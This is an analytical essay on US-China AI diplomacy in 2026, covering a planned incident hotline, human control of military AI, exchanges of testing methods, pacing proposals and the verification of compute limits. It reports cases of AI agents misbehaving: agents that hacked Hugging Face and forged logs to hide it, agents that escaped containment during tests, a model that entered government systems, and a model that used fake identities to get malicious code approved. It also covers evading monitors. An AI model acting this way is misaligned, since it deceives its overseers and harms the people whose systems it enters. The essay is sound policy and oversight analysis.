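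On November 16, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the advanced chips that China needs to train AI models. The new restrictions also cover data centers in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, adds that the most advanced American chip China can still buy with a license is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies have ordered few. On November 24, Caixin reported that the United States had also put several Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, including one linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

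Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks. These views are compatible, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles while building more of them. But in Geneva in 2024 the Chinese delegation spent part of its only meeting protesting against American restrictions, and the new restrictions give it more grounds for protest. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the presidents embraced and praised each other but left the disputes over chips unresolved. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip restrictions to test the relationship.

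### Has the new dialogue met?

The two governments have probably not held the exchange since September. On November 17 EconoTimes reported that they had not announced a date, and on November 24 Abiri still described the exchange as due in November. By December 5 neither government had announced that the exchange had taken place.

The governments could have met quietly, but China's Commerce Ministry disclosed the New York session within days, so their silence this time is some evidence that they have not met again. Headlines such as *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, can mislead. That report was about Bessent's speech of November 10, in which he said that the two countries had established a dialogue but did not say that it had met again.

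Nothing in either government's account suggests that the presidents discussed in Shenzhen how to test models or what to report, the work that officials had put off in September. On a generous reading, their conversation could still count as the November exchange, since the texts provide only for an "exchange" and don't specify who would take part. Bessent had also said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue.

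Obama and Xi's 2015 promises on hacking also came with a deadline for a first meeting, and their ministers met in time. The 2026 text sets a date but, unlike the 2015 text, doesn't specify who will attend. This makes the deadline easier to miss, because no particular official is expected to be there.

### Who runs the talks, and what would trigger an alert?

Neither government has publicly named an official who leads the dialogue. Bessent has spoken for the American side, and the September session was part of the trade consultations, where his counterpart has usually been Vice Premier He Lifeng. By contrast, security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 Geneva meeting.

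Putting AI into the trade talks has the advantage that they happen often. The New York round was the eighth, while the separate AI dialogue of 2024 met only once. Bessent and He also have direct access to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks too, much as the trade conflict from 2017 probably weakened China's promise on commercial hacking. The trade negotiators also would not be the ones handling an AI emergency. That would more likely fall to people in intelligence agencies, military commands or AI companies.

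The incident channel is even less defined. The public texts do not specify which office would staff it in either capital, which events would require an alert, or what steps would follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical accident could look like an attack. On the Chinese side, Yuyuan Tantian wants the governments to decide which events they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one of them fails to report.

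Two recent incidents show how hard the first of these decisions is. In June 2026, during OpenAI's own training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records. In a British security test, an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both models were American, but neither incident was aimed at China. The September texts do not say whether Washington should have told Beijing about either incident, or whether a government has to report an accident at a private company.

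The governments also have little practice in agreeing on such definitions. Yuyuan Tantian says they first need to settle what counts as a "major risk" and what behavior shows that a model is seriously out of control. It quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who suggested that his state could build trust with China first because Washington would move slowly. A state cannot run a warning line between national governments, but his remark suggests that some American politicians expect little from the federal government. Abiri calls the channel a good first step, but because it operates only after something has gone wrong, he thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

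The delay in opening the AI channel is not yet unusual. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline 71 days after signing the agreement on June 20, 1963, and by December 5, 2026, 71 days had passed since the White House announced the AI channel. But the 1963 negotiators had settled the technical details before signing, while the presidents in 2026 announced the channel and left its design for later. That is closer to how Clinton and Yeltsin began their early-warning center, which never opened.

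### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting near Miami in mid-December. The agenda announced so far is mostly trade. In September they extended their tariff truce by only two months, ABC News reported, and Reuters expects the Miami meeting to decide both the truce's future and a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods on each side. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with a "very realistic" view of the relationship.

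The Washington promise of a dialogue will rise to a 1 if officials hold the overdue exchange before Miami or announce it there. The channel will score a 1 only once somebody has used it, even if only to send a test message.

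## Which AI agreements could the United States and China carry out soon?

The September promises left almost all the details to officials, and analysts in both countries have suggested how to fill them in. Their most practical proposals need no inspectors and do not limit how powerful a model either country may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls such steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments might accept these measures because they would not change the balance of power.

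| Proposal | Who could run it | What the other country could see | Score it could soon reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Foreign ministries, with AI testers on call | Whether notices and test messages arrive | 1 |
| Human control of major military decisions | Defense ministries and arms control officials | Published rules and joint exercises, but no software | 1 for the exchange, 0 for the promise |
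| Exchange of testing methods | The two countries' AI testing institutes | The methods themselves | 1 |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists | AI regulators and police | How openly released models behave | 2 for open models, otherwise 1 |
| Restraint in attacking nuclear command and infrastructure | Military and intelligence commands | Only intrusions that its own defenders find | 0 |

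### An incident channel that works

The most detailed design comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Elmgren and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The paper defines an incident as a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior of an AI system that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and attacks clearly ordered by a state.

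This definition sets the bar too high for accidents that are already happening. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and forged logs to hide it, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed that summer that agents had escaped containment during tests of their hacking skills. A break-in like that might hurt nobody. But if it happened at a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. An unauthorized entry across the border should therefore be enough to trigger a notice. A workable text could be this short:

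> Each government will notify the other when it learns that an AI system developed or operated in its territory has entered computers in the other's territory without permission, or has put lives or essential services there at serious risk. It will send a first notice within six hours and a fuller one within three days. The other government will acknowledge each notice within one hour. A notice is not an admission of fault.

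The reporting period starts when the government learns of the incident, because discovery can take a long time. The Next Web reported that another group of agents ran a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers noticed. One unofficial proposal, *Incident reporting*, would allow 48 hours for a report. That is reasonable for a full account, but a government that finds an intruder in its power grid may have to decide sooner whether to retaliate. The existing line between the two defense ministries is no faster. Elmgren and Koh write that setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice.

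Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department receive the notices, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the leading American companies. The department already has duty officers for the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The Chinese recipients would be the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political crises are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

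AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions the value of crisis lines to Beijing because China has a record of not answering them. That is a good reason to ask only for an acknowledgment, which a duty officer can send without waiting for the leaders.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing body, modeled on the two countries' yearly talks on safety at sea, that would agree on definitions and review each incident afterwards. China has canceled those talks in protest before, so the hotline for AI incidents should run separately from the new body.

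A more serious problem is that governments know only what companies tell them. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that the nuclear centers exchange notices about the governments' own actions, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI. Some of this year's break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to report severe incidents, but it normally gives them 15 days, and the reports go to the state rather than the federal government. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated reporting channels between developers and the authorities in China.

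Al-Sayed is right that poor reporting at home would make many notices late or incomplete, but the line would not be pointless, because the governments could also use it to ask questions. If Chinese engineers found a strange agent in a hospital network, Beijing could ask Washington about it, and Washington could ask the companies. Over time, each government could also compare the intrusions its own defenders found with the notices it had received, to judge roughly how well the other was keeping the promise.

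### What an alert would contain

Suppose an American company is testing whether its newest AI agent can break into a simulated network. Someone has left the test machines connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent gets into the computers of a real port operator in Ningbo, China. Engineers notice, shut the agent down and call the US government, which notifies Beijing.

| Part of the notice | What it would contain | What it should leave out |
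|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent left a test and entered the port operator's computers | The test tasks and scores, which would show how capable the model is |
| Timing | The first known entry, and the hour the company stopped the agent | How the company monitors its agents |
| Traces | The internet addresses the agent used, the accounts it created and the files it left | Working attack code |
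| Responsibility | The company's name, and a statement that no government agency ordered the intrusion | The model's files, design and instructions |
| Doubts | Whether copies of the agent or stolen passwords may still be in use | Anything Washington knows only from spying on Chinese networks |
| Next step | A duty officer's contact details and the time of the next notice | Guesses about causes |

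The hardest choice is how much to disclose about the attack code. If the agent used a software flaw that nobody had fixed, the port would need to know which product to disconnect. But since 2021 China has required software makers to report new flaws to the government within two days, and American officials worry that Chinese intelligence uses the reported flaws. The notice should name the product, and the AI company should send the details to the product's maker. Warning the victim still carries some risk, because even the product's name gives a skilled hacker a hint.

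The statement about responsibility is the most valuable part of the notice and the hardest to check, because a government could attack the port and then blame a runaway test. The traces would make this deception harder, since the port's engineers could check whether the listed accounts and files existed and whether all activity stopped at the stated hour. An attacker who wanted to keep access would have to lie about details the engineers could check. The notice should also separate confirmed facts from suspicions, because agents that forge logs, as those at Hugging Face did, can mislead their own makers.

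Beijing would acknowledge the notice within the hour and later confirm whether its engineers had removed the agent. It would not have to reveal what was on the computers, which matters if the port also serves the navy. Either government could still defend its networks or prosecute the company.

### Human control of military decisions

Biden and Xi promised in Lima in 2024 that humans would control the use of nuclear weapons, and Bessent says Trump and Xi extended the idea in Shenzhen to major military operations. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. A usable text would need to define "major" and require that the person deciding has the authority and information to refuse. AsiaOne reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition of "meaningful human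 control" so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy.

Neither country can inspect the other's military software, so each would have to rely on indirect evidence. Each could hand over its unclassified rules on AI in weapons and describe which steps in detecting an attack it lets AI perform, without naming the systems. Officers from both countries could also act out a false alarm together and show who would have to confirm what before anyone gave an order. None of this would prove what a command system does, but a false account would have to stay consistent for years with purchasing notices, exercises and defectors' testimony, though that kind of evidence took 17 years to emerge about the Soviet biological weapons program.

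China's Foreign Ministry has assigned AI issues to its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for them. The opinion article *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (RealClearWire, 2026) called for a cabinet-level meeting on limits for military AI before the end of the year, but neither government has announced one.

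Requiring a human decision may also protect people less than it seems to. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that even when a person gives the order, AI can amplify leaders' mental blind spots, speed up a crisis and overwhelm them with information. The Lima promise does not address these risks. A better promise would also cover the information that reaches the leader. For example, each government could promise not to treat an AI warning of an attack as confirmed until people had checked it against sensor data that no AI had interpreted. This would be as hard to verify as the Lima promise, but each government would have a strong reason of its own to comply.

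### Exchanging methods for testing models

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, thinks the two countries should begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. He compares these tests to crash tests for cars, with the difference that a model keeps changing after its release. Officials could compare ways of organizing red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. He would not let them share the prompts that make a model disclose sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge that some tests contain.

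The text could therefore list permitted and forbidden subjects. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the natural American participant. China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions whose leading figures include Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

This is the easiest of the five promises to check. Both institutes could run the same test on the same openly available model and compare the results. If the results differed, they would usefully learn that one of them was measuring badly. Some informal evidence of agreement already exists. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called its results similar to his company's.

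One objection to sharing tests is that a good test can help a rival. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass the test, or use the test to measure progress toward a dangerous ability. Sharing only the method and keeping the questions secret removes most of this risk, though knowing how to measure an ability still helps a little in building it.

Testing is also still patchy in China, where only five of the ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year, according to a count by the research group Concordia cited in Jewish World Review. That limits what American testers would learn, but it makes the exchange more useful to Washington, because people anywhere can misuse a badly tested Chinese model. Scientists also need to be able to meet. Xiao (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI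 Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that chances to meet have become scarce, and that researchers worry that taking part could make later travel harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists

Bessent described this goal most clearly in May, when he said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The goal does not require either government to restrain itself. Kimmel, *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, reports a poll of 13 experts who rated twelve subjects for feasibility and importance. Seven were former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six took part in unofficial talks on AI. The risk from non-state groups came out near the top, as did AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The former officials were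 less optimistic, and rated only two subjects as more likely than not to lead to a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

Fixing software looks like the better place to start. Thousands of companies in both countries run the same free programs, so one repair can protect them all. An American lab that found a flaw would tell the program's maintainers, as security researchers do now, and the two governments would only have to encourage this and pay for some of the work. Anyone could read the published fixes. Hackers could use them to attack computers that nobody had updated, but this risk already exists.

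Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first limited its release, gave Beijing a reason to take part. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype, then worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests in the same forum that Washington consider letting China use these tools for defense. That seems unlikely soon, because attackers could use them too. Sending fixes to the maintainers of the affected software would give China some of the protection without giving it the model.

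Cooperation on securing model files would be harder. A thief who copies a trained model's files can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The two governments could promise to warn each other if criminals stole such files, but they could hardly inspect each other's defenses, because American companies consider Chinese spies among the most likely thieves.

The makers of open models publish the files for anyone to download, so users can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Many leading Chinese models are open, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. An agreement could require each country to test models before their open release and hold back any that give serious help with biological weapons or attacks on essential services.

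Outsiders could check this promise better than most promises about AI, because they could download the model and test it themselves. But China would lose more from restrictions. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes how low-cost open models have won Chinese companies users worldwide. The Chinese government already requires security assessments before models go public, while American companies submit theirs voluntarily. Washington would therefore first need a law or firm agreements with its companies. Defenders also use open models, and Xiao writes that one from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the agents at Hugging Face.

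A high threshold could answer much of this objection, because it would hold back only the few models that give attackers real help. The governments would still argue about where to set it, but a shared testing method would give them a firmer basis for that argument. The promise would also cover only criminals who act independently of the state, and that independence is often hard to establish.

### Restraint in attacking nuclear command and infrastructure

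Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, AsiaOne reported. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems, energy, finance or healthcare by itself. Under either proposal, a general could still order an attack on a hospital, so neither replaces the UN experts' peacetime rule against damaging infrastructure.

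A limit on autonomy would require little sacrifice, because commanders already want to control autonomous operations, in which a mistake could be catastrophic. Al-Sayed points out that some military networks carry both ordinary and nuclear orders, and that the 2022 US nuclear policy review left room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. An agent that entered one of these networks by mistake could therefore cause a nuclear crisis without touching a weapon.

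The agreement would have to protect types of system, such as links that carry launch orders, rather than specific places, because a list of places would serve as a target list. A government that doesn't know which networks carry nuclear orders still couldn't be sure of avoiding them. It could keep its agents out of all military communications in peacetime, but intelligence agencies on both sides would resist that.

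Nobody could confirm that the other government was complying. A defender who finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose the target, let alone who gave the order. Since each government already accuses the other of hiding in its networks, sceptics can reasonably doubt the value of another promise. A promise would at least give military lawyers and commanders a rule to apply when they design these tools, and the incident channel would let a government that found an agent in a protected system ask about it before responding. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Tsinghua researcher Xiao repeats her point that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of AI-powered military crisis is. Starting with nuclear command still makes sense, because a mistake there would do the most harm.

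### The case against talking

Many American critics expect Beijing to use talks to weaken the export controls on advanced chips. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, accepts that talks on AI safety may help relations but wants Washington to tighten the controls at the same time. Singer, who favors talks, agrees that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" trade.

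During this year's May summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but the department tightened its rules again in November. The approvals probably had more to do with trade and Nvidia's sales than with AI safety. The critics' worry is still reasonable, because the same officials now handle both trade and AI safety.

Others think the talks will produce nothing, and their best evidence is the single meeting in Geneva in 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Agreeing beforehand on the subject and on which kinds of experts attend could prevent a repeat, but it would not help if Beijing only wanted to discuss chips. RealClearWorld's *Why Beijing Ignores Washington's Red Phone*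 (2026) describes announcements of new military channels as a ritual that seldom has practical effect. Kimmel concedes that both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing, and that China may gain from dragging talks out.

Sharing information could also expose sensitive details, since descriptions of incidents show which systems failed and discussions of testing show what a country can measure. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public, China Daily reported. This protects secrets, but governments that share only public information will learn little except how the other side interprets it. For a first meeting, that may be enough.

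In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits, noting that the naval treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talk. Japan later left the naval treaty, and the Soviet Union cheated on the convention. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also told the Brookings event that arms control is the wrong model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He prefers standards and guidelines. These arguments are strongest against limits on what each country may build, but they are weak against an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods, since neither country would gain much by secretly breaking such a promise.

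Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense rivalry makes diplomacy essential and that racing ahead without it would be "deeply irresponsible". The strongest support for his argument is that this year's escapes by AI agents were accidents, and a government that mistook one for an attack would have no tested way to ask the other government about it.

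### What Chinese analysts object to

Analysts at Fudan University call chips the most consequential and easily verified test of both governments' sincerity. They say the American terms for selling the H200 include giving the US government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing, which raises Chinese fears of tampering. They think China is unlikely to accept such conditional sales as a substitute for fair access to the market. They also see Bessent's wish to build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them abroad as part of a contest over who writes the rules. A Chinese official who agrees has reason to see an exchange on testing as a way to export American standards.

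Xiao objects more to the timing. After the release of Kimi K3, Washington debated whether Chinese companies had copied American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation, and Bessent suggested sanctions. Xiao asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This would be a small concession as a courtesy, but a formal rule would give Beijing a way to delay American controls indefinitely through frequent meetings. Xiao also criticizes China for not publishing clear goals for the dialogue, which has let the United States set much of the agenda.

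Opinions differ on the role of trade officials. Before the September session, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side (Chen, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, 2026). The Fudan analysts value how often the trade teams meet but expect the talks to lean toward export controls and other trade matters. Xiao emphasizes a different weakness, an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities know the most about advanced AI while governments make the decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that the work will need technical evaluators, security officials and diplomats as well as politicians.

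Bessent and He Lifeng could continue to sponsor the dialogue while named technical officials meet on their own schedule to discuss testing. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and gradually expanding them into a fuller crisis system. A tariff dispute would be less likely to cut off those contact points if the foreign ministries ran them.

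## Could the two countries verify limits on the most powerful AI?

None of the measures in the previous section would stop either country from building a more powerful model. In 2026 the heads of two leading American AI companies began asking for a limit on how far or how fast AI may advance. If the limit also applied to China, each government would want to know whether the other was keeping it. If both admitted inspectors, they could probably check a limit on very large data centers within a year or two. Checking what the computers inside are doing would take longer, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check how capable a model is.

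### What a limit could cover

| What the limit covers | What a checker would need to see | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model | Records of what the chips computed | Split the work up or call it something else |
| The size of data centers | Buildings, power supplies and chips | Build many smaller sites |
| Pace, such as a wait before a new model helps to build the next one | Which models a company's researchers are using | Keep the new model's existence secret |
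| Measured ability | Tests of the real model | Hand over a weakened copy |

Lawmakers already use training compute to define which models a law covers. California's law on advanced AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A threshold like this is easy to write down, but developers can dispute which work counts toward it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, while exempting work such as narrow safety research. They expect companies to relabel their work, so they would rather count some harmless projects than miss some that speed AI up. If the exemptions proved too hard to judge, they would drop some of them. An international inspector would have the same disputes with a government.

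### What the companies proposed in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea. The employees asked a government because every company might be safer if all of them slowed down, but one that slows down alone falls behind (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

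Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some evidence for the speedup. It reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though that does not mean eight times as much progress.

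Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and democratic governments would finally try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has since started working with some outside evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies have joined, encourages similar steps.

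In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with a speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company might lengthen it over time.

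*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests these waits in a forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecast's assumptions, but that reason would hold under many others. Amodei had written of gaining an extra year or two. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day promise to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

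OpenAI proposed limiting ability instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that companies agree on perplexity limits and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

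Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, adopted the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The idea is therefore still far from an agreement two governments could sign.

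Anthropic's chief scientist replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

The main one is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage where a model practices tasks and developers reward good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

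Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. He worries that a cap would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misbehaving models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

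Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into pieces in different ways and test on different collections, so their scores are not comparable. This matters more between countries, and American and Chinese officials would need a common test text that neither country's models had seen in training. Creating one is feasible, but a developer could still submit a deliberately weakened model.

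Tests of finished models have the same weakness, and they are also becoming too easy for strong models. Companies often justify a release by showing that a model is too weak to do certain harm, and a limit on ability needs the same kind of evidence. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this is getting difficult to show, because a model that passes every available test might be able to do much more.

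### How much hardware a large run needs

Limits on hardware look easier to verify. Suppose the two countries banned training runs of 10^27 operations or more, ten times California's threshold, and one of them secretly tried to complete such a run in 100 days.

1. 100 days are 8.64 million seconds.
2. A chip like Nvidia's H100, from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it manages 35 percent of this, or 3.5 × 10^14.
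3. In 100 days, one chip therefore completes about 3 × 10^21 operations.
4. Dividing 10^27 by this gives about 330,000 chips.
5. With its share of the servers, network and cooling, each chip draws 1.4 to 1.5 kilowatts, so the whole run needs 450 to 500 megawatts.

That is roughly the average electricity use of 400,000 American homes. At about $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost some $10 billion. The site would need high-voltage lines, a large substation and rows of cooling equipment, all of which are hard to hide.

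The cheater could cut these numbers to about 130,000 chips and 250 megawatts by using a newer chip that is two and a half times as fast and draws a third more power. Spreading the run over 300 days instead would cut the original numbers by two-thirds, to 110,000 chips and about 160 megawatts.

Limiting each data center to 100 megawatts would slow the training of a model of that size but not prevent it. By the same arithmetic, a 100-megawatt site holds about 69,000 of the older chips, which would take 480 days to finish the run. A developer could finish sooner by joining several sites together.

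### Six ways to check

Researchers have worked on verification methods for several years. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues listed ten, from satellite images to chips that transmit data about their own activity. The methods fall into about six groups, and some are much closer to use than others.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and sales records | How many chips a country might have | Usable for American designs, poor for Chinese ones |
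| Satellites and power data | Where the large sites are | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether a declared site holds the declared chips | Old method, but no agreement covers AI |
| Devices on chips or networks | Where chips are and what kind of work they do | Location checks nearly ready, most others still research |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether a training run happened as described | Research only |
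| Interviews and whistleblowers | What the staff know | Beginning at American companies |

A few factories make nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia's come mainly from one company in Taiwan. An investigator could add up the chips the factories produced and subtract those found at declared sites. The difference is the most that a secret site could hold.

Smuggling makes the chip total less certain. At a congressional hearing, a member said the Chip Security Act would require location verification for advanced chips and require companies to alert the government when they detected diversion (U.S. Congress, 2025). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei was still asking Congress to pass the bill in November 2026. A bigger gap is that China also makes its own chips, including Huawei's, and Washington cannot see the factories' records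 unless Beijing opens them.

Satellites can track a data center from the start of construction, and infrared images show its heat once it is running. Private analysts already do this with commercial satellite images. Electricity records would help, but a foreign government would have to ask for them. Neither source shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Power demand swings during a large training run because thousands of chips pause and restart together, but operators can smooth out these swings.

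Inspectors visiting a site would compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared list, much as New START inspectors compared warheads with one. They would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. If an operator had diverted one chip in ten to secret work, an inspector who examined the activity records of 44 chips would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip. If the operator had diverted one in a hundred, the inspector would need to examine about 460.

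This works only if the records are accurate and every chip is on the list, so the visits depend on the chip count. It also brings back the problem that inspectors can learn things useful to an attacker. Many data centers hold customers' files, some do military work, and a model's files are small enough to steal.

Some checks could be built into the chips themselves. A simple example is a location test, in which a trusted computer sends a chip a message and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the computer. Nvidia has developed software for locating its chips, which customers can choose to install. China is wary of such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down.

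Other devices would sit on the cables between chips and limit traffic between small groups of them. Pretraining a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering a user's question needs only a few chips, so a company could still serve its customers but could not pretrain a new model on the restricted chips. Each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the devices or used them to spy, and engineers have not yet tested one against a determined government.

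In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out a full scheme for checking AI training by repeating parts of it. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep the training data and a log of the run. Inspectors would later pick some snapshots, re-run short stretches of the training between them and check whether the results matched.

A developer who lied about the run would risk a mismatch at any point the inspectors chose to check. Rounding differences between chips make two honest runs differ slightly, so the test needs a tolerance, and a cheater might stay within it. The inspectors would also need the model and the data, which no company will give to a rival state. They could do the work in a sealed facility that both countries had examined, but nobody has built one. The test also cannot detect chips that the developer never declared.

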